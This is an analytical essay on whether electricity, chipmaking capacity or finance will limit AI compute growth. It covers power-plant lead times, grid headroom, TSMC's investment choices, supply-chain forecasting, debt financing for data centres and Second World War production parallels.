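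The 20 gigawatts of servers that Patel expected American companies to add in 2026 would therefore need about 33 gigawatts of power plants. The 200 gigawatts a year that he thinks EUV machines could support in 2030 would need about 330.

### How long new supply takes

| Source of power | Lead time in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grid connection for a very large data centre | Often until about 2030 |
| Large transformer | 2–4 years |
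| Large gas turbine | 3–5 years, or up to 7 in one estimate |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 4–6 years |
| Solar farm or large battery | Usually 1–2 years to build, plus any wait for a grid connection |
| Nuclear reactor | About 10 years |

A combined-cycle plant burns gas in a turbine and uses the waste heat to make steam that drives a second turbine. It is the most efficient kind of gas plant but the slowest to build. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that turbines and the transformers that connect power plants to the grid used to arrive in about 18 months and now take three to four years. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* gives a figure of seven years for turbines.

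GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi make nearly all of the largest gas turbines. In July 2026, GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Its orders and reservations had reached 122 gigawatts by the end of September, and it expected at least 130 by the end of the year (GE Vernova 2026). Siemens Energy had a backlog of almost 70 gigawatts in August (Penrod 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). It also plans to make 50 percent more transformers by 2030, or only about 11 percent more each year.

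Nuclear power can't add much before the 2030s. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, each took about ten years to build. Data centre companies have signed conditional agreements to buy power from 45 gigawatts of planned small reactors, up from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Buying from an existing plant is quicker, and Amazon is buying 1.2 gigawatts from Comanche Peak in Texas. But that deal redirects power that already supplied the grid, and Amazon won't receive the full amount until 2032.

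### What the grid can spare

Grid operators must meet demand on the worst day of the year, so they count only the part of each plant's capacity they can rely on then. Solar farms and batteries each add over 20 gigawatts a year to the American grid, but solar farms produce nothing after dark and most batteries run down in a few hours. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the country gains only about 15 gigawatts of dependable capacity a year. Data centres have to share that with factories and other new customers.

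Whether a region can take another large data centre depends on its headroom:

*headroom = dependable supply − peak demand − required reserve*

PJM's latest capacity auction, for 2027–28, secured about 134 gigawatts. That left a reserve of 14.4 percent instead of the 20 percent PJM wants, a shortfall of 6.5 gigawatts. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect spare capacity across the United States to run out by 2027. They also expect power companies to complete less than 10 gigawatts of gas plants a year until 2028, because satellite images show too few plants in advanced construction to exceed that.

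### Flexible grid contracts

A grid needs its last few gigawatts for only a few hours a year, so a data centre that can cut its demand at those times needs less new supply. In June 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, approved two such arrangements. The first is for data centres with their own generators, which agree to a limit on what they take from the grid. A 1,000-megawatt site might agree to take no more than 100 megawatts. The second lets a site without generators connect for its full demand, but ERCOT can order it to cut back when power lines are full. A 150-megawatt site might have to drop to 100 megawatts at those times until the grid company builds more lines. If that happened for 100 hours a year, the site would lose only 0.4 percent of its electricity.

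Patel thinks that covering peaks in demand with batteries or rarely used power plants could free up about 20 percent of the American grid, or roughly 200 gigawatts. That is probably too optimistic for batteries. Once a grid has enough four-hour batteries to cover short peaks, the remaining risk comes from longer peaks, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues find that on most American grids another four-hour battery now adds little. They think data centres could free up tens of gigawatts if their operators were willing to cut demand, but that regulation and commercial contracts will slow this down.

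### Generating power on site

Companies that can't wait for a grid connection are building their own power plants. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power because the generators are on the customer's side of the electricity meter. In Virginia, its utility told Vantage Data Centers to expect a wait of many years for a connection. Vantage trucked in eight gas turbines and has run on them since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*.

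Large turbines are the hardest generators to get, so developers are turning to smaller ones, such as reciprocating engines, which burn gas in cylinders like a truck engine, and fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) count 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centres, up from 12 a year earlier. One of them, INNIO, plans to raise its engine production from 3.5 gigawatts a year in 2025 to about 10 by 2030. The supply of large turbines is widening too. In *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, Sonal Patel (2026) reports that the Italian maker Ansaldo Energia is selling in the United States again.

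Far more on-site power has been ordered for AI data centres than is running. SemiAnalysis tracks 75 gigawatts of firm orders, about 20 of which came in the second quarter of 2026. Holbrook and colleagues and Cleanview both expect only about 3 gigawatts of American data centres to run on such power by the end of the year. Using satellite tracking, the IEA also found many projects at an early stage.

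Air permits are one reason for the gap. A gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year usually needs a full federal review, which can add years. With good emission controls, a plant reaches that limit at about 260 megawatts, far below what a gigawatt campus needs. Developers also need a pipeline with enough guaranteed gas and skilled workers to build the plant. Combined-cycle plants depend on boilermakers, and the United States has only about 10,200 of them.

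Running a data centre off the grid is also technically hard. The power drawn by chips training a model can jump by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts. Elon Musk's company xAI had to add 150 megawatts of batteries at its Colossus 1 site in Memphis to smooth the load. Some AI companies accept more outages to spend less on backup equipment. Meta aims for only 99 percent availability at many of its new AI data centres, which allows more than three days of downtime a year.

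### One site on schedule, one site stuck

OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, shows how fast a site can be built when the grid can supply it. Its developer, Crusoe, broke ground in June 2024, had the first buildings running by September 2025, and planned to reach the full 1.2 gigawatts, in eight buildings, by mid-2026. On that schedule, the whole project takes two years, about as long as a new fab needs just to start production. Oracle, which runs the site, has said it could grow to 20 buildings, but the grid can't supply more than eight until new power lines are ready in several years, according to The Information.

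Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico is off the grid and has gone much more slowly. It is meant to have 1.3 gigawatts of computing equipment and 2.45 gigawatts of generators.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | A pipeline company agreed to deliver gas by 15 August 2026 |
| November 2025 | The developer applied for air permits for two turbine plants, each just under the 250-ton limit |
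| December 2025 | State officials objected that the limits were too tight to enforce |
| March 2026 | The state postponed its decision after about 7,155 public comments, and its land office refused the pipeline a route |
| April 2026 | The developer gave up on turbines and applied again with fuel cells |
| May 2026 | The federal energy regulator began a full review of the pipeline |
| August 2026 | The pipeline missed its deadline, and New Mexico's Supreme Court halted the air permit process |

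In June, SemiAnalysis expected first power in 2029. By September, it estimated that gas could arrive in April or May 2027 and that the plant could reach full output in mid-2028. Switching to fuel cells cut the expected nitrogen oxide emissions by about 92 percent but didn't solve the pipeline problem.

### Can AI companies afford to pay more?

Patel argues that electricity is such a small part of the cost of AI that companies can buy more expensive power. He estimates that a combined-cycle plant costs $1,500 per kilowatt of capacity and thinks AI companies could pay as much as $3,500. S&P Global (2026) puts combined-cycle at $2,293, solar at $1,118 and a ten-hour battery at $2,103.

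The table compares these prices with Patel's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt of AI data centre. The costs are based on 1.7 gigawatts of gas plants per gigawatt of servers, except for the off-grid plant, for which Holbrook and colleagues give the total cost.

| Power supply | Cost per gigawatt of servers | Compared with $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle, Patel | $2.5 billion | 5% |
| Combined-cycle, S&P Global | $3.8 billion | 8% |
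| Off-grid gas plant, Holbrook and colleagues | $5 billion | 10% |
| Patel's upper price | $5.8 billion | 12% |
| Solar and batteries | At least $8.6 billion | 17% |

The solar figure is a minimum, because it includes only enough batteries for ten hours and nothing for a run of cloudy days.

Going from the cheapest option to Patel's upper price adds about $3.3 billion, or roughly 7 percent of the data centre's cost. Patel similarly calculates that doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of running an H100 only from $1.40 to about $1.50 an hour.

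Delay costs much more. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, estimates that a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year, so an off-grid plant that saved one year of waiting would pay for itself about twice over. Holbrook and colleagues use $100 billion a year, but that figure is based on the prices AI companies charge for access to their best models. Even the lower estimate supports Patel's claim.

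### Is power already holding AI back?

Gartner says the availability of power now constrains AI capacity. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, forecasts that American data centres would be 19 gigawatts short in 2035 even if grid companies connected new supply at a record pace every year (reported in Tom's Hardware, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*). Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the country has enough electricity and that the problem is getting it to the data centres.

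In April, a claim spread widely that about half of the American data centres due to open in 2026 would be delayed or cancelled. Many writers repeated it, including Wilkins in *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open*. It came from the research firm Sightline Climate, which expected 12 gigawatts of capacity to open in 2026 but found only about 5 under construction.

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reply in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves. They say many of the delayed projects were announcements with no equipment on order and no realistic chance of opening that year. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its 2026 forecast by only about 1 percent for cloud companies' own sites and less than 5 percent for rented ones. SemiAnalysis sells these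 forecasts and doesn't publish the data behind them, but its objection to counting announcements is sound. In April, companies had asked ERCOT to connect more than 410 gigawatts of large projects, and most of those can't be real because the total is nearly five times Texas's record demand.

Turbine backlogs also overstate how many power plants companies will build, because some buyers have put down deposits without having a site, hoping to resell their place in the queue. One place sold for 16 percent above the factory price, or 46 percent with all costs included. Such resales do show that turbines are scarce.

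Local opposition stops fewer projects than headlines suggest. At least 12 states had bills to pause data centre construction by April 2026, and several Indiana counties had adopted pauses, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found that these places had few or no serious projects. Opposition can still delay a well-funded site, as it did in New Mexico.

The chip market is better evidence than either side's forecasts. Chiam and colleagues concluded in March that chips had replaced power as the main shortage. After that, memory prices kept rising and TSMC planned to raise N3 wafer prices. Buyers probably wouldn't pay those prices if they expected to lack the power to run the chips. This evidence is indirect, because companies order chips many months ahead and could still run short of power when the chips arrive.

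Patel's argument is weaker for 2030. He expects engines, turbines, fuel cells and other sources to supply a total of hundreds of gigawatts by the end of the decade, but 200 gigawatts of new chips a year would need about 330 gigawatts of power plants every year. The three large turbine makers could together produce about 60 gigawatts a year, only some of it for AI. Even the lower EUV ceiling of 92 gigawatts of chips, which allows for other uses of the machines, would need about 150 gigawatts of power plants. Power could therefore become the tighter limit if chipmakers approached their EUV limit. AI companies could put more data centres abroad, though more than 70 percent of AI data centres are still in the United States. Patel says the companies are already building quickly in Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India.

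### Power and gas for the fabs

Making chips takes much less electricity than running them. An EUV machine draws roughly a megawatt, so the 700 machines that Patel expects by the end of 2030 would need less than a gigawatt in total. VerWey compares a fab's electricity use to that of 50,000 homes, which would average about 60 megawatts in the United States. The largest leading-edge sites, which have several fabs, use hundreds of megawatts.

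Much of the electricity demand from chipmaking is in Taiwan, where the power supply is vulnerable. TSMC uses roughly 9 percent of the island's electricity, or almost 3 gigawatts on average, and its 13 planned Taiwanese fabs will add to that. Taiwan shut its last nuclear reactor in May 2025, and gas now generates nearly half of its electricity. Almost all of the gas arrives by ship in liquid form, and the island can store less than two weeks' supply. A leading-edge wafer spends three to four months in the fab, so a long blackout could ruin months of work, and building more power plants in the United States would not replace the lost chips.

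Fabs also need helium, which carries heat away from wafers during processing. Producers separate it from natural gas in only a few countries, mainly the United States and Qatar, so trouble at a gas plant can cut the supply of both helium and natural gas. Wilkins mentions that helium was running low in 2026. If there was a shortage, it can't have reduced TSMC's leading-edge output much, because the company was raising N3 production faster than expected that autumn.

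## Why did chipmakers not build more capacity earlier?

TSMC spent less on buildings and machines in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although AI companies were already struggling to get enough of Nvidia's chips. The main reason was risk. A leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion and takes three to five years to reach full output. The owner bears most of the loss if demand has faded by then, but chip designers and AI companies get most of the gain if demand is strong.

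### The cost of an idle fab

Most of a fab's costs are the same whether it is busy or not. Suppose a company spends $20 billion on a fab that can process 30,000 wafers a month, and spreads the cost over five years. That comes to $4 billion a year, or about $11,000 per wafer when the fab is full and $22,000 when it is half full, not counting staff, chemicals and electricity.

Chipmakers recover little of what they spent on machines by selling them. In Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*, Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, says that Intel scrapped machines for an older process and sold them "for pennies on the dollar". Intel then ran short of capacity for chips that customers still wanted.

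### A rule for how much to build

Economists call this kind of choice the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose a unit of capacity costs *c* a year and earns *r* in a year when customers need it, after materials and other running costs. If *P* is the chance that they need it, its expected profit is

*r × P − c*

Customers will almost certainly need the first units, so these are worth building. *P* falls with each further unit, and the company should stop when the expected profit reaches zero:

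*P = c ÷ r*

In an invented example, a unit of chipmaking capacity costs 40 a year and earns the foundry (a company that makes chips for others) 80 if customers need it. The foundry stops adding capacity when the chance that customers will need the last unit falls to 40 ÷ 80, or 50 percent, so demand will exceed capacity half the time. But the same unit earns 400 for the whole supply chain, including the chip designer, the cloud company and the AI company. The whole chain would earn most if the foundry kept adding capacity until that chance fell to 40 ÷ 400, or 10 percent.

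If demand is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150 units, the foundry builds 100 and the whole chain would want 140:

| | 100 units built | 140 units built |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of units in use | 87.5 | 99.5 |
| Foundry's average yearly profit | 3,000 | 2,360 |
| Whole chain's average yearly profit | 31,000 | 34,200 |

The extra 40 units would raise the chain's profit by 3,200 but lower the foundry's by 640, so the foundry won't build them unless someone pays it to. Greater uncertainty widens the gap. If demand could be anything from 0 to 200, the foundry would still build 100, but 180 would maximize the chain's profit.

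The gap between what a foundry earns and what the whole supply chain earns is hard to measure but probably large. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told Tom's Hardware that AI chips used less than 0.2 percent of the world's wafers in 2024 but brought in roughly 20 percent of chip revenue. That is about 100 times the average revenue per wafer, and much of it went to the chip designers.

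TSMC could keep more of this money by charging more. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in July 2026 that he wouldn't suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, because customers couldn't survive it. He also joked that he was jealous of memory makers' 86 percent gross margin, compared with almost 68 percent at TSMC. Moderate prices keep customers loyal, but they give TSMC less reason to build enough capacity for the highest demand.

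The rule treats a possible gain and an equal possible loss as cancelling out, but a company that fears a very bad outcome will build less than the rule suggests. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that investing $52 billion to $56 billion carelessly would be a "big disaster".

### Gluts and TSMC's spending

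Chipmakers had a recent reason to be nervous about adding capacity. TSMC's shipments fell 21 percent, from the equivalent of 15.3 million large wafers in 2022 to 12 million in 2023, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2024). Its operating margin fell from 49.5 to 42.6 percent.

The slump was worse for memory makers, who lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. That September, the trade group SEMI forecast that spending on fab equipment in South Korea, where Samsung and SK hynix are based, would rise 41 percent to $22 billion in 2024 as demand for memory recovered (Taipei Times, 2023). This implies that spending in 2023 was only about $16 billion.

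TSMC also cut its plans. In June 2022 it had budgeted $40 billion to $44 billion for that year and expected to spend over $40 billion again in 2023 (Taipei Times, 2022). Over the two years it spent about $15 billion less than its planned minimum. The figures for 2022 and 2023 below come from the data site TickerLeague, and the later ones from TSMC.

| Year | TSMC's capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $35.0 billion |
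| 2023 | $30.2 billion |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion |
| 2026 (budget) | $60–64 billion |

In hindsight, AI demand caught TSMC "flat-footed", as Chiam and colleagues say, since its spending did not pass its 2022 peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began. But its caution was reasonable in 2023, when its customers were buying a fifth fewer wafers and AI accelerators were a small business. Even in 2025, accelerators brought in less than 20 percent of its revenue. More wafer capacity was also less urgent because AI companies could outbid phone makers for wafers, and packaging was scarcer at first.

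The effect of the cuts became clear in 2026, when fabs started in 2023 could have been producing N3 wafers. Higher spending can't make up for this quickly. Wei said in January that the 2026 budget would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027, and that TSMC was investing for 2028 and 2029.

TSMC's capital spending has also stayed close to a fixed share of its sales. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* puts it at around 30 percent of revenue over three years. TSMC's own figures give about a third in 2024 and 2025, and about 35 percent for 2026. A company that invests this way expands after its sales rise, and because fabs take years to build, it falls behind whenever demand speeds up.

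### How forecasts shrink along the supply chain

An AI company's forecast reaches a maker of fab equipment only after passing through cloud companies, chip designers and foundries. Each of them has to commit its own money, so each has a reason to plan for less than its customer asks for.

AI companies themselves are unsure how much computing power they will need. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said that small changes in weekly or monthly growth lead to very different outcomes one to two years later (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., 2026). A company growing 10 percent a month will be about 10 times as large after two years, while one growing 12 percent a month will be about 15 times as large. A company that buys enough computing power for 12 percent monthly growth but grows only 10 percent could go bankrupt.

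Suppliers also know that customers exaggerate their demand. When chips are scarce, buyers order the same parts from several suppliers and later cancel some orders. Rasgon thinks chip executives have "precisely zero" real visibility into demand. If four successive suppliers each plan for 15 percent less than their customer asks for, the last one plans for 52 percent of the original forecast.

Actual growth rates are also lower further down the supply chain. The figures for the two AI companies come from Josh You's estimates in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

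| Company | What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Spending on computing | 4× |
| OpenAI | Spending on computing | 3× |
| AI chip designers | Computing power sold | 2.5× |
| TSMC | AI accelerator revenue, forecast for 2024–29 | 1.5–1.6× |
| ASML | EUV machines planned, 2026 to 2027 | 1.3× |

Caution explains only part of this decline. Anthropic and OpenAI have been growing faster than the rest of the market, and better chip designs get more computing power from each wafer. TSMC's January forecast is a five-year average, and ASML's machines also make chips for phones and PCs.

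Before setting the 2026 budget, Wei spent three or four months gauging demand more directly by asking cloud companies what they used AI for and checking their finances. TSMC also tracks the progress of data centre buildings and server racks so that its chips don't end up in storage.

### TSMC's revisions in 2026

Even with these checks, TSMC had to raise its forecasts repeatedly:

| Date in 2026 | Forecast revenue growth for the year | Capital budget | Equipment needs, compared with the end-2025 estimate |
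|---|---|---|---|
| January | Close to 30% | $52–56 billion | 1.0× |
| First quarter results | — | Top of that range | 1.5× |
| July | Slightly above 40% | $60–64 billion | 1.9× |
| October | 44% | $60–64 billion | — |

The final equipment figure comes from a September talk by TSMC's Hou, reported in TrendForce's *TSMC Equipment Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026). Taipei Times (2026) reported the 90 percent increase as a rise in TSMC's total spending, but the budget rose by only about 15 percent. The equipment figure probably includes machines that TSMC will receive and pay for after 2026. Wei said that machines had become more expensive, which accounts for some of the budget increase.

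TSMC also expanded its building plans. In the spring, it planned nine phases of wafer fabs and packaging plants for 2026, according to TrendForce. By September, it was building nearly 20.

In October TSMC raised its sales forecast again but left its capital budget unchanged, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported. This was probably because machines were scarce and little of the year was left, rather than because TSMC had become more cautious. Analysts expect it to spend much more in 2027. The average forecast is $75 billion, and the investment bank UBS expects $90 billion, according to 张.

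Such a fast increase could end in another glut. AsiaAI.FYI warns that companies may be ordering too much equipment because they fear shortages, and that equipment makers would then suffer heavy losses if AI demand slowed.

### Sharing the risk

Customers and governments can persuade a foundry to build more by taking on some of its risk. The table applies several such arrangements to the earlier example, in which demand is between 50 and 150 units. It also includes higher prices and competition, which change the foundry's own incentives.

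| Arrangement | Chance that the last unit is needed | Units built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100 |
| A government pays a quarter of the cost | 37.5% | 113 |
| Customers pay half the cost and can't get it back | 25% | 125 |
| The foundry doubles its earnings per unit | 25% | 125 |
| Each order it turns away also costs it 80 in later business | 25% | 125 |
| Customers pay 30 for every unit they leave idle | 20% | 130 |

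A prepayment reduces a foundry's risk in building capacity only if the foundry can keep the money when the customer no longer wants the chips. Otherwise it is effectively a loan, which TSMC doesn't need. The company had $110 billion in cash and securities in June 2026, and in 2025 its operations brought in about $32 billion more than it spent on capital projects.

Firm orders can have the same effect without prepayment, provided the customer must pay for capacity it doesn't use. Many customers are now asking for capacity years ahead. The chip designer MediaTek, for example, has asked TSMC and the packaging company ASE for more capacity from 2027 to 2029, according to Taipei Times. But a request is less binding than a contract, and a foundry that has seen customers cancel orders will treat it with caution.

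A customer can also pay for the factory, as some have offered to do for SK hynix's memory lines. Elon Musk's planned Terafab might become a processor factory funded this way. According to 张, Wei said in October that TSMC was open to different forms of cooperation but would have to run the plant. If Musk's companies paid for the building and machines, they would bear much of the loss if the plant stood idle, while TSMC would supply the expertise, which is harder to buy.

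Government subsidies lower the cost of building, but some of that money only covers the extra cost of building in a particular country. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 points later. It also says it chooses overseas sites based on customers' needs and government support. A subsidy can therefore move a fab from Taiwan to Arizona without increasing global capacity.

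Competition gives TSMC another reason to build, because a customer it turns away may not come back. Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung has won work on two Tesla chips, which TSMC will also make, and has entered Nvidia's data centre supply chain. Intel has the American government's support. Neither company can relieve a shortage quickly. Wei says a customer needs two to three years to design a product for a new process and another one to two years to ramp it up. Still, when an analyst asked about rivals in July, Wei said he considers the competition every time he plans capacity.

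### Do longer lead times slow investment?

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that AI companies' computing power would soon grow more slowly, because larger expansions take longer and investors want to see results before paying for the next one. It estimated these lead times:

| Investment in computing | What the company has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent GPUs | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy GPUs | About 6 months |
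| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Have an existing fab upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new leading-edge fab built | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the lead time. If a company expands tenfold, waits two years for the results and then expands tenfold again, its computing power grows about 3.2-fold a year. If it has to wait four years, growth falls to 1.8-fold. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI, growing 2.2-fold a year, would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing hardware around 2030, but that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

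Epoch AI also gave reasons the effect might be smaller. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in only 122 days. Investors might also learn to use tests of AI models to predict returns before the finished product earns money.

So far, the slowdown hasn't appeared at the largest AI companies. OpenAI's spending on computing has been tripling each year, faster than the growth rate that Epoch AI expected to fall. This is partly because a leading AI company can grow by taking a larger share of all AI computing power, without waiting for new fabs. A later Epoch AI study found that most of that computing power probably belongs to or serves other companies. The argument fits chipmakers better because they have to wait years to learn whether an investment was right, and TSMC's spending rose only after its sales had.

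### Is money the limit?

Investors have been willing to lend AI companies far more than those companies earn. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt linked to the plan.

About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A separate company borrows the money, buys the hardware and leases it to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the hardware if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which profits from making the TPUs, guarantees most of the debt:

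| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid before B | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2, repaid before B | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Lenders thus accepted some of Anthropic's risk without a guarantee, but charged 2.75 percentage points more for it. That would add $660 million a year in interest on the $24 billion part. The other $15.2 billion of debt pays for data centres at five sites, and Google would cover some of the losses if the company that rents them stopped paying.

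Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the limit in the near term. Anthropic's revenue has since risen to a rate of more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, which supports that view. The Information argues instead that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. It cites a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of data centre demand by 2030, which could require almost $7 trillion. Its article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller cloud companies with weaker credit than Google or Broadcom. These companies could well struggle to raise money even while Anthropic borrows easily.

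Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, which would take up to about $690 billion if each gigawatt cost as much as in the first deal. Financing on that scale is untested. A handful of suppliers would guarantee much of the debt, and a fall in AI demand would hurt their sales just as the guarantees came due.

These loans also do little to reduce TSMC's risk of building a fab that later sits idle. They pay for chips and data centres, and lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the hardware arrives. A fab that TSMC starts in 2027 may not reach full output until 2030 or later, and Anthropic's five-year lease includes no orders for that fab's chips. To take on that risk, AI companies or their backers would have to promise payments that begin several years from now, for chips that no one has designed yet.

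## How fast did industries expand in the Second World War?

American military aircraft production roughly doubled every year from 1939 to 1944, and machine tool production grew almost as fast until 1942. The computing power of new AI chips has been growing faster than either, about 2.5-fold a year, although the number of chips has grown by only about a third.

| | Military aircraft | Liberty ships | Synthetic rubber, long tons | Machine tools |
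|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,100 | 0 | — | $0.2 billion |
| 1940 | 6,000 | 0 | — | $0.4–0.45 billion |
| 1941 | 19,000 | 2 | — | $0.78–0.84 billion |
| 1942 | 48,000 | 540 | 3,700 | About $1.3 billion |
| 1943 | 86,000 | 1,240 | 182,000 | Below 1942 |
| 1944 | 96,000 | 720 | 670,000 | Below 1942 |
| 1945 | — | — | 756,000 | — |
| Growth per year to the peak | 2.1× | 2.3× (from 1942) | 5.9× | 1.9× |
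| Decision to volume output | 2–2.5 years | 1.5 years | 3 years | About 1 year |

The aircraft and ship numbers are rounded official totals. The rubber figures come from PSLC, a site about polymer science, and cover only GR-S, the main type of synthetic rubber.

### Aircraft and Willow Run

In May 1940, President Roosevelt called for enough capacity to build 50,000 planes a year. The industry built almost that many in 1942. Much of the early growth came from existing factories. In 1941, the Office for Emergency Management's *Defense* bulletin reported that the government had expanded every aircraft and engine plant in the country.

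New plants took longer. Ford began building an enormous factory at Willow Run, Michigan, in the spring of 1941 to mass-produce the B-24 bomber, but the plant completed only a few dozen in 1942. Ford had made expensive steel dies to stamp out parts, as it did for cars, but the Army kept changing the design. The company also struggled to find and keep workers at a site far from most housing. In 1944, about three years after construction started, the plant was making over 400 bombers a month. A leading-edge fab needs a similar amount of time.

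Aircraft production grew much faster than American metalworking as a whole. *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* (Ristuccia and Tooze, 2013) calculates that American metalworking output rose 4.6-fold between 1939 and 1944, or about 1.4-fold a year. Aircraft output rose about 45-fold over the same period, mostly because metalworkers and their machines moved from making cars and appliances to making weapons.

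### Liberty ships

The United States built the Liberty ship, a simple cargo ship, to replace those that German submarines were sinking. The government announced the programme in January 1941, and a Baltimore yard delivered the first ship at the end of December. By 1943, American yards were finishing more than three a day.

Much of this capacity was new because American shipbuilding had collapsed before the war. Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade* counts 2,708 Liberty ships from 18 yards. Workers built large sections separately and joined them. Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3* describes four cranes lifting a 200-ton deckhouse aboard in one piece. The first ship took about eight months from laying the keel to delivery, while a typical ship in 1943 took about six weeks. Output fell in 1944 because the yards were switching to faster ships and because new construction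 had exceeded losses every month since December 1942.

### Synthetic rubber

Synthetic rubber had the highest growth rate in the table because it started from almost nothing. It also came closest to failing. Japan's conquest of Southeast Asia in early 1942 cut off 97 percent of America's natural rubber (Alexander Field, *The World War II US Rubber Famine*, 2026).

Standard Oil of New Jersey had a plan ready by November 1940. Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending agency, cancelled it in February 1941 because he didn't want to waste public money on expensive plants. He then offered to pay for four small demonstration plants. The hardest ingredient to obtain was butadiene, a gas with no other commercial use. No one had started building a butadiene plant when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

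The US government eventually paid about $700 million for 51 plants in its synthetic rubber program. Butadiene, the main ingredient, could be made from petroleum or alcohol. Oil companies preferred petroleum, which was expected to yield cheaper rubber after the war but required more complicated plants and an untested process. According to the West Virginia Encyclopedia, work on the first alcohol-based unit at Institute, West Virginia, began in April 1942, and the unit was producing by January 1943. The three largest petroleum plants did not start until 1944. By the end of June 1944, about three-quarters of all the butadiene made had come from alcohol.

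Because of the delays, synthetic rubber output in 1943 was less than half of the planned 400,000 tons. When synthetic rubber became plentiful in 1944, shortages of other inputs held back production of rubber goods. Manufacturers had to blend it with natural rubber for almost every product, and the blend took up to a third more labour to process. A lack of milling capacity limited output from January to August 1944. A shortage of workers followed, and in early 1945 the factories ran short of carbon black, a filler used in tyres. Unused synthetic rubber piled up, much as surplus processors would if AI companies had too little memory.

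### Machine tools

A machine tool is a power-driven machine that shapes metal, such as a lathe or a grinder. Weapons factories couldn't start production without them, just as a fab can't start without lithography machines. According to American Machinist, Mason Britton, who worked out the government's system for allocating machine tools, found that officials wanted new plants but didn't realize the buildings would be worthless without the tools.

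TIME's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools* reports that the machine tool industry grew from 43,000 to 110,000 workers between 1939 and 1941. Deliveries rose from $200 million to $840 million, so deliveries per worker increased by about 64 percent. Some of that increase probably reflects higher prices and work done by other companies. A 1941 article reprinted in The Twentieth Century's *1941 mechanical engineering* (2013) describes toolmakers contracting out parts and even whole machines. Factories that had made printing presses and hoists also began to make machine tools.

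Longer working hours could raise output further. *Army may send skilled men back to work* (1941), a news report from that May, reported that only 5 percent of the industry was running on a full 24-hour schedule. Roosevelt asked for longer hours and had the War Department look for skilled workers among the men it had drafted.

Machine tool output still fell short of demand. In early 1942 the War Production Board, which directed war manufacturing, asked for $166 million of machine tools a month. That December, it announced that unfilled orders exceeded $1 billion, or nine months' work (Wairarapa Times-Age's *Machine Tools*, 1942). Toolmakers were therefore producing a little over $110 million a month, or about $1.3 billion a year. In dollar terms, this is less than seven times the 1939 figure, which is inconsistent with the Board's statement that production was 15 times greater.

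During the war, tool orders took a long time to affect weapons output. TIME's *Tooling up for 44-54?* noted in 1942 that soldiers were using weapons made six months earlier, in plants that had opened in 1941 with tools ordered even earlier.

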